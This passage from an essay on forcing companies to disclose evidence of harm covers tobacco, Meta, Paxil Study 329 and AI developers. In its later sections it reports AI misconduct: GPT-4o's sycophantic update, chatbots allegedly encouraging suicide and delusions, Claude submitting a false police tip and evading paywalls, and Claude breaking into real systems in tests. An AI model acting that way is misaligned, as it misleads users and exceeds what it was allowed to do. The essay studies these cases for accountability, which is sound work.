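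Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter, tried to get another science panel by suing ten companies on behalf of almost everyone in the United States with PFAS in their blood. In 2023 an appeal court threw out the case, *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company*, because he could not trace the chemicals in his body to any particular company.

Unlike Hardwick, chatbot users know whose product they used, and the developer's logs record every session. A settlement could pay a random sample of users, including satisfied ones, to share their logs and answer questions about their health. Speed would be a bigger obstacle, because the C8 panel finished about seven years after the court approved the settlement, and a developer would replace its model many times in that period. The study would need to track features that last from one model to the next, such as flattery or attempts to prolong a conversation.

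### The tobacco archive

Unlike DuPont's settlement, which created new evidence, the American tobacco settlements obliged companies to publish their old files. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in 1994 and obtained tens of millions of pages through discovery. The companies claimed privilege over many of the most sensitive documents. The judge found that they had abused it and ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. The companies fought the order as far as the Supreme Court and lost. In May 1998 they settled and agreed to pay for a public document depository in Minneapolis and another in England.

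That November, 46 other states reached a joint settlement that required the companies to post documents from the states' lawsuits on public websites. The companies had to include a searchable index and keep the documents online until 2010. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades, and she extended the requirement to 2021. The University of California, San Francisco, copied the files into a permanent library that now holds more than 14 million documents.

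Readers can use the archive without hiring a lawyer or proving an injury, and they can check whether a lawyer has quoted an incriminating memo fairly by reading the routine memos around it. But even the tobacco settlement let companies withhold documents they claimed were privileged or trade secrets. A company that expects its documents to end up in such an archive may also write less down.

Later settlements have copied the idea. In 2021 the consultancy McKinsey agreed to publish tens of thousands of documents about its work for opioid manufacturers, and the e-cigarette company Juul agreed to release its files in a settlement with North Carolina.

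### Meta's research and its settlement

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, use AI models to choose what each person sees next. Meta's research on the effects has come out in stages. In October 2023, 33 states sued the company in federal court and blacked out the passages taken from its files. A less redacted complaint followed a month later. In it, the states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. In November 2025, a filing by school districts and other plaintiffs revealed the study that Meta had stopped, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta accused its opponents of relying on cherry-picked quotations.

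Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. The California Attorney General alleged that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the states' investigation found that Meta had documented harms to mental health internally. Within ten days, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The judge entered the settlement as a final judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the trial produced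 evidence but ended in the settlement without a finding.

Meta must accept an independent auditor, whom it chooses jointly with the states. The auditor can interview staff and see raw data and non-privileged internal documents and messages. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind the company. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, notes that New Mexico had failed to get such an auditor in the court order it won against Meta earlier that month.

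The public will see much less than the auditor does. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor's findings will be summarized publicly, and that the settlement gives private individuals no new right to enforce it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. A parent who wants to know how often strangers contact children on Instagram would then depend on what the summaries include.

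Even the full reports may not answer that. In an interview for *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), lawyer Matthew Lawrence interpreted the text as requiring a check on whether Meta has introduced the promised time limits and age checks. He saw nothing that required anyone to monitor compulsive use. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, noted that the terms do not rule out measuring harm. She expected the states to finalize the auditor's work plan within 90 days, and wanted the plan to include asking users whether they sleep and concentrate better.

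Meta has also announced that it will set up an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. Cooper searched the settlement for this commitment and could not find it. Unless it appears in some other binding document, Meta can abandon the plan. The experts Hendrix interviewed do not mention a public archive of Meta's documents, and neither does Bansal and Hendrix's account of the terms.

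| | Tobacco, 1998 | DuPont, 2004 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Companies publish them online | No archive, though Bilott had already filed many with regulators | The auditor can read them |
| Research on harm | Money for a public-health foundation | A survey of 69,030 people and a science panel | A foundation that Meta has promised separately |
| What the public learns | Anyone can search the documents | The panel's conclusions and published studies | Summaries of the audits |

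The states had reasons to accept less than the tobacco terms. Lawrence noted that the Supreme Court could have overturned a victory on appeal, because the justices had not approved the states' legal theory that faulty design caused the harm. Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, told Hendrix that companies challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech under the First Amendment. She thought the states had obtained more by agreement than any legislature could have. But a company can consent to an archive just as it consents to an auditor, and the states in the tobacco cases insisted on an archive.

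Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so more of Meta's files may still come out.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, many of them romantic. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any trial. They did not disclose the terms.

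The same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. The state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm, and put profit ahead of their safety. Character.AI defends its safety record, and had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. A state may be less inclined than a bereaved family to accept a secret settlement, because it has no medical bills to pay and its attorney general answers to voters.

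In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The alleged harms include assistance with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states also cite the products' flattery and imitation of human feelings as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

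These are still allegations. Much of the support that Bernard and Hendrix describe was already public, including OpenAI's own statements and whistleblowers' warnings. The states have yet to show what the company measured internally. A message describing dependence as a goal would strengthen the manipulation claim considerably, but one that only celebrated longer conversations would not, because users also talk longer to a chatbot they find useful.

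OpenAI has contested similar claims by families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and discuss methods in another. The conversation logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but a jury would have to decide how much it contributed to his death.

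The eight states filed separately, and Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider much the same claims. OpenAI will have to defend its secrecy before several judges, and one may unseal a document that another would keep sealed. Bernard and Hendrix count five new private lawsuits in the same week, which add to the pressure.

In November 2025, a federal magistrate in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy and that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant, but a more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of that size would contain about 2,000 examples, enough to estimate the rate precisely. However, a protective order bars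 the publishers from using the logs outside the lawsuit. People alleging manipulation would need their own court order, and a judge might find their request disproportionate to a case about one user.

### Trade secrets

A lawsuit over disability benefits in Idaho is one of the best examples of a court forcing disclosure of how an automated system works. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health and social care, used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell sharply, some by more than a third, people asked how the formula worked, and the state replied that it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, sued on their behalf in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

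The formula turned out to be a set of calculations in a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs' experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records it planned to build the formula on because they had errors or gaps. The people affected could not have found this flaw by examining their own budgets. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula's budgets were arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to develop a replacement and to let about 4,000 people challenge their budgets more effectively.

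The case depended on due process, a right that people have against governments. That right requires an agency to explain why it is cutting a benefit, and secrecy makes a proper explanation impossible. Someone challenging a private company needs a different legal basis, usually a contract or a statute.

Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 for breach of contract, among other claims. The company's nH Predict software estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to overrule doctors and that its staff refused to share the estimates when asked, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth says the software is used to guide care and isn't used to decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue, which allowed the case to move toward discovery.

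The families also allege that the software has a 90 per cent error rate, because 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. They say only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. UnitedHealth could settle the question by disclosing how long the software estimated patients would need care and how long they actually needed it, but only discovery is likely to make it do so.

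Some trade-secret claims are justified. A competitor that obtained a model's parameters could copy it, and an applicant who knew exactly how software scored CVs could game it. A court can protect the company by letting an expert examine the model under a protective order. It has less reason to keep the results secret, because a table of error rates by age group reveals little about how to build the product.

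### Sealed files and early settlements

Companies can also win secrecy because nobody objects. The defendant wants its files sealed, the plaintiff wants a quick payment, and a busy judge approves what both sides request. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in roughly half of 115 large product-liability cases, usually without explaining why.

In 2015 Kentucky settled a lawsuit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies of the company's documents. The remaining set stayed under seal in a county courthouse. The health news site STAT went to court in 2016 to unseal it and won, but Purdue's appeals delayed the release until 2019. By then thousands of other plaintiffs were suing the company. If the documents had become public in 2015, some of those lawsuits might have started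 earlier.

Individual plaintiffs have understandable reasons to accept confidentiality. A family with medical bills gains nothing directly from publication, and a company will often pay extra for silence. But confidentiality hurts other people with similar injuries, who have to start their own discovery from scratch. Bilott avoided this problem by sending the evidence to regulators before his clients settled. Many protective orders now forbid that, so a plaintiff's lawyers need to ask early for an exception to share safety evidence with public authorities.

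### Employees who take the documents out

An employee can reveal a document that no plaintiff knows to request. In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager, to help fix problems at its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. She found contaminated medicines and bottles with the wrong pills, and urged the company to stop shipments. It dismissed her in 2003. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. In 2010 the company paid $750 million, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs. Eckard received about $96 million of the payment.

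That law worked because public health programmes had bought the drugs. It offers little to an employee who learns that a chatbot manipulates private subscribers, though it might apply if a developer lied about a system it sold to a federal agency.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for eleven of the twelve problems surveyed, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey also recorded what girls believed about Instagram's effects, which is weaker evidence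 of cause than an experiment.

Leaked documents can be selective because the person copying them decides what to take, but they can give investigators enough information to demand the rest. Within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, a group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. That investigation led to the states' lawsuit and eventually the 2026 settlement.

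AI staff have more protection than they did a few years ago. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, and has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that harms 300 users in 300 separate conversations would not meet this definition, and neither would a biased hiring model. An employee who reported either would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers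 reports of suspected lawbreaking.

European Union whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, so an engineer in the EU who reports such a system is protected even if the system harms users one at a time.

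## Experiments the producer ran and kept private

A randomised experiment is better evidence of what a product does to people than a memo or a leaked slide, and often only the producer has run one. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on depressed children and teenagers. Regulators had approved the drug, sold as Paxil and Seroxat, only for adults. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other patients, and many were giving paroxetine to teenagers.

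### Study 329

In Study 329, which began in 1994, doctors in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo. The company's plan, written before the trial, had two main measures of success: the change in a depression score and the share of patients who improved substantially. Paroxetine did not clearly beat the placebo on either. Scores fell by about 11 points on paroxetine and 9 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a 1998 memo, company staff advised against saying on the label that the drug's benefit to adolescents was unproven, because that would be "commercially unacceptable".

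The 2001 journal article called paroxetine effective and generally well tolerated, relying on measures that the protocol had not named. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the academics named as authors. She appeared in the small print, credited with "editorial assistance". The sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, then sent the article to doctors who prescribed the drug to adolescents.

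The company's files recorded the suicidal behaviour, but some of it under other names. During a trial, doctors describe each patient's problems on case report forms, and the sponsor sorts the descriptions into standard categories. For a reanalysis published in 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms of 34 per cent of the participants. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they judged that the sponsor had filed some events under milder terms, such as "mood lability" instead of "suicidality". They counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour and no more than two on placebo. The 2001 article had reported 5 on paroxetine. The numbers are small, and the new categories also involve judgement, but they published their coding so that others could check it.

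### The parents and the pooled trials

Parents who saw a child become suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant could not easily tell whether the drug was responsible, because depression itself causes suicidal thoughts and doctors tend to prescribe the drugs when a patient is getting worse. Mark Miller's 13-year-old son Matt killed himself in 1997 after a week on the antidepressant sertraline. The family sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, and lost after the judge refused to admit their expert's evidence that the drug could cause suicide.

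In February 2004 Miller and dozens of other parents and patients spoke at a public hearing held by the FDA's advisers. Many had lost a child, though a few credited antidepressants with saving a life. The FDA had advised against paroxetine for patients under 18 in the summer of 2003, after GSK gave regulators unpublished results. It had also asked other manufacturers for their trials in children.

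Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, had reviewed this material. According to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, he counted 54 serious suicide-related events among 2,298 patients on a drug (2.3 per cent) and 24 among 1,952 on placebo (1.2 per cent). If the trials are treated as one large experiment, the chance of a gap that wide would be under 1 per cent if the drugs had no effect. His superiors thought the companies' descriptions of the events were too inconsistent to rely on and did not let him present the finding at the hearing, but a newspaper revealed it.

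The FDA then had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing who had taken a drug. The final analysis pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* reports that, among 4,587 young patients, about 4 per cent of those on a drug showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on placebo. None of the patients killed themselves. In September 2004, after a second hearing with more testimony from families, the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The FDA ordered the warning for all antidepressants the next month.

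### What random assignment adds

At those rates, the drugs cause about two extra cases in every 100 young patients, and no single patient's history can show whether the drug caused that patient's case. The Millers faced this problem in court.

The trials could answer the question for the group as a whole because chance, not a doctor's judgement, decided who got the drug. The two groups should therefore have been about equally ill at the start. The placebo group also showed how many cases to expect without the drug, a number the Woburn investigators had to estimate from national rates.

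Case reports lack this comparison. The FDA collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and Psychiatric Times lists their problems: most cases go unreported, publicity increases reporting, some people report the same event twice, and many patients take several drugs. The parents' testimony was a collection of case reports, and it probably helped most by making the trial data hard for the agency to ignore.

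Study 329 was also small, with fewer than 100 patients in each group. By the formula given earlier for hiring tests, reliably distinguishing 4 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 1,140 per group. An honest article about the study would have raised an alarm but not settled the question, and a company could truthfully have said of one small trial after another that the increase was not statistically significant. Settling the question required combining the trials, including the unpublished ones.

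A weakness of the pooled result is that most of the trials recorded suicidal events only when a patient or doctor brought them up. Patients with other side effects may have talked to their doctors more and so mentioned suicidal thoughts more often. In many of the trials, every patient also answered a question about suicide on a depression questionnaire, and those answers showed no increase on the drugs. Defenders of the finding reply that a weekly questionnaire can miss a sudden crisis, the kind of event parents had described.

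### The New York lawsuit

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for consumer fraud. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents and published only one, which gave doctors a false impression of the drug. Because the claim was about deception, the state did not have to prove that paroxetine had harmed any particular child. GSK settled in August without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

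Because of this posting requirement, *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could analyse a complete set of the manufacturer's trials of the drug, published or not. Earlier analyses had used only the trials that companies submitted to get a drug approved.

Britain's drug regulator spent more than four years investigating whether GSK had committed a crime by withholding the paediatric results. It gave up in 2008 because the law at the time did not clearly require a company to report trials outside a drug's approved use. In the United States, GSK pleaded guilty in 2012 to unlawfully promoting paroxetine for under-18s, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs.

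### The dispute over the warning

Some researchers think the boxed warning did more harm than good. In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues reported that, by the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents in eleven US health plans was 31 per cent below its earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22 per cent above theirs. Completed suicides had not changed. A 2024 systematic review in *Health Affairs* concluded that the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased suicide deaths.

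Critics replied that hospital codes for psychiatric-drug poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. *Duty to Warn* defends the warning by citing the trials, which also found more agitation and hostility on the drugs. Both sides may be right, since antidepressants could make some young people suicidal while the warning frightens others away from a treatment that would have helped them. The evidence on the drugs is stronger, though, because it comes from randomized trials, whereas other changes after 2004 could have affected the trends used to judge the warning.

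The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) summarises an analysis that judged the drugs' benefits much greater than their risks. The analysis found them most effective for anxiety and only modestly effective for major depression, the condition for which doctors most often weigh the warning. By then the FDA had extended the warning to patients up to age 24.

### Registers of trials

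Outsiders cannot request the results of a trial they do not know exists. In September 2004, two weeks after the GSK settlement, the editors of eleven leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. Companies wanted their successes in those journals but could not know in advance which trials would succeed, so they had to register them all. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose from about 13,000 to 23,000 between May and October 2005.

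Registering a trial discloses that it exists and what its sponsor planned to measure, but not its results. A US law of 2007 therefore required sponsors of most drug trials to post results, normally within a year of finishing. A 2020 study by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the 4,209 trials that were due to report, and for 64 per cent if late postings are counted. Companies complied more often than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021.

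Posted results are also summaries prepared by the sponsor, so a reader could not have learned from them that "mood lability" included suicidal behaviour. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on adolescents as sparse and the safety reporting as incomplete.

### OpenAI's flattering update

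Software companies routinely run randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version of a product, leave others on the old one, and compare how the two groups behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual candour how such a test can miss a harm.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together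 weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test did not catch the model's sycophancy, because the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had chosen to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. None of these would count against a model that pleases people with bad advice, and Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate flattering replies more highly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

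OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT‑4o update within days and promised that behavioural problems such as deception could block future releases. No law required it to publish an explanation, but users had been posting embarrassing screenshots, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The explanation gives no figures from the A/B test, such as how many users took part, how strongly they preferred the flattering version, or how much longer they talked to it.

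Unlike GSK's recoded trial results, those figures would not measure the harm, but the conversations might. If OpenAI kept the chats from both groups, an outsider could score them for flattery, much as Le Noury and colleagues rescored the case report forms, and the comparison would still be between randomly assigned groups.

### Estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI then claimed 800 million weekly users, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each.

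Collections of transcripts lack this denominator, and OpenAI did not have to supply it. The company also chose the definitions, with advice from clinicians, and built the software used to look for the signs. At such low rates, the software's mistakes matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users, the reported rate would be 0.1 per cent even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

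The percentages also cannot show whether ChatGPT causes crises, because people already in crisis may turn to it for help. Comparing users of different versions could show this. Suppose that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania on an ordinary version and 0.14 per cent on a flattering one. Detecting the difference would take about 34,000 users in each group. The total of 68,000 is about one in every 7,500 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. The FDA needed years of trials by several companies to collect about a fifteenth as many patients. A developer could find the answer in a test it already planned to run, provided it checked for signs of crisis as well as thumbs-up ratings.

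OpenAI has run and published one longer experiment, with MIT's Media Lab. They assigned each of about 1,000 adults a text or voice chatbot and a kind of conversation to have with it over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first.

Anthropic has published figures on how often its Claude models flatter users. The programmer Willison quotes its 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. These figures are more useful to a worried user than an average over all conversations, which requests for computer code would pull down. Here, too, the producer decided what counted as sycophantic.

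### A false tip to the police

Developers also test AI models before release and during training, and sometimes the tests affect outsiders. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming that it might have information on a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

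Two days after that call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on the incident's wider pattern. It sorts the cases into four types, including cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have and cases where it evaded restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency and briefed the White House. Readers can't check whether the impact was minimal, and Philadelphia's police, the only affected body whose view is public, sounded more concerned than Anthropic.

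A company can also miss incidents in its own records. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

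### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 both companies began admitting outside assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

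A producer can still redact an outside review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, unlike readers of the 2001 article on Study 329.

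The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic published and what it knew. In August the company had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version, the company put its best estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

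OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the result as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but credits the company for choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to admit any.

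Most of this work concerns dangers other than bias or harm to users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces the project most relevant to manipulated users, a six-week effort to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. The results could show whether the company now has the check it lacked in April 2025. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors routinely cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, alongside misuse and security.

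The companies also choose their assessors. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess, but one evaluator it chose, the consultancy Accenture, sells help with adopting AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also concedes that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Drug companies cannot choose their reviewers at the FDA, which employs its own and receives the full results of the trials the companies rely on for approval. Even so, Mosholder's count became public in 2004 only after an outcry.

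### What a register of AI experiments would need

The antidepressant case suggests that developers could make some of these disclosures routine by registering important experiments on users before starting them and reporting the results whatever they are. Each entry in the table addresses a failure in one of the cases so far.

| What the developer would record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The experiment's existence, before it starts | GSK allegedly published one of at least five paediatric trials |
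| The versions compared, including changes to training and hidden instructions | Changes that looked harmless separately made GPT-4o sycophantic together |
| The number of users in each group and the length of the test, with children counted separately | Percentages alone give no idea of how much the result owes to chance |
| The main measures, including at least one of harm | OpenAI's test measured approval and use |
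| The date and reason if the test ends early | Meta allegedly dropped a study after finding harm |
| Results on every registered measure | The 2001 article switched to more flattering ones |
| Where the logs are, how long they will last and who may recode them | "Mood lability" concealed suicidal behaviour |

The register could not cover every A/B test, because a large software company may run thousands a year, many of them on minor details such as button colour. A sensible rule might cover tests that change how a model talks to people or scores them and that involve more than a set number of users. For hiring software, the measure of harm would be the gap in scores between groups. Pre-release tests need an entry too, since a developer that runs an evaluation ten times and reports only the best result has misled its readers, even if it fabricated nothing.

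Developers would object that entries reveal their plans to competitors. Drug companies objected too, and the 2007 law lets them delay posting results for products that regulators haven't yet approved. Even a six-month delay would protect an AI developer fairly well, given how soon it replaces its models. The logs are a harder problem because they contain people's private conversations. They would have to stay with the developer or in a secure archive. Approved researchers could recode them there, and the register would publish only totals.

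Companies can also be punished for being more open. In 2014 Facebook researchers published an experiment that had altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week, and the public was furious that nobody had asked for consent. Companies that ran similar tests and said nothing escaped criticism. A compulsory register of experiments would remove the advantage of staying silent, but it would also show how many experiments people are in without knowing it, and some developers might respond by measuring less.

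A register of AI experiments would be harder to enforce than one for drug trials. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies needed to publish in them, whereas an AI developer can release a model without any journal's approval. Existing state laws on AI reporting do not solve this problem. But New York made GSK post its trial results three years before Congress required the whole industry to do so, and the states now suing OpenAI could ask for a register of experiments in the same way. They would need to attach a penalty that someone is willing to collect, since the FDA's fines have done little to make trial sponsors report on time.

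## Rights of each exposed person to be told

A register of experiments would help researchers, but people who had been in one still wouldn't know it. Some right-to-know laws make producers inform each exposed person directly. Women on the contraceptive pill and workers handling chemicals won such rights in the United States between 1970 and 1983. Job applicants are now trying to use a credit-reporting law from the same period against an AI developer.

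### The pill hearings and the leaflet

More than eight million American women were taking the pill by 1970. In 1968, British researchers estimated that one in 2,000 women on the pill was hospitalized each year with a clot in a vein, compared with one in 20,000 women not taking it. Manufacturers described the risk in material for doctors, but many doctors did not tell their patients. In 1969 the journalist Barbara Seaman set out the evidence in *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill*. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who was already investigating the drug industry, read it and opened hearings in January 1970.

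Nelson called doctors and scientists to testify, but no women who had suffered side effects. Alice Wolfson and other members of a Washington women's group stood up in the audience and asked why no patients were testifying and why women were serving as guinea pigs. Television crews filmed them. In a *Newsweek* poll soon afterwards, two-thirds of women on the pill said that no doctor had told them about its dangers.

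In March Charles Edwards, the head of the FDA, promised a leaflet in every packet. His staff's draft was about 600 words long. Manufacturers and the American Medical Association objected that it would frighten patients and come between them and their doctors. The leaflet that the FDA ordered in June was little more than 100 words long. It named blood clots as the most serious known side effect but gave no figures, and it told women to ask their doctors for a booklet with the rest. Women therefore still had to get most of the information from the doctors who had failed to pass it on. The FDA did not require a much fuller leaflet until 1978. Two years later it adopted rules for leaflets with ten other kinds of drug, but the Reagan administration cancelled them in 1982.

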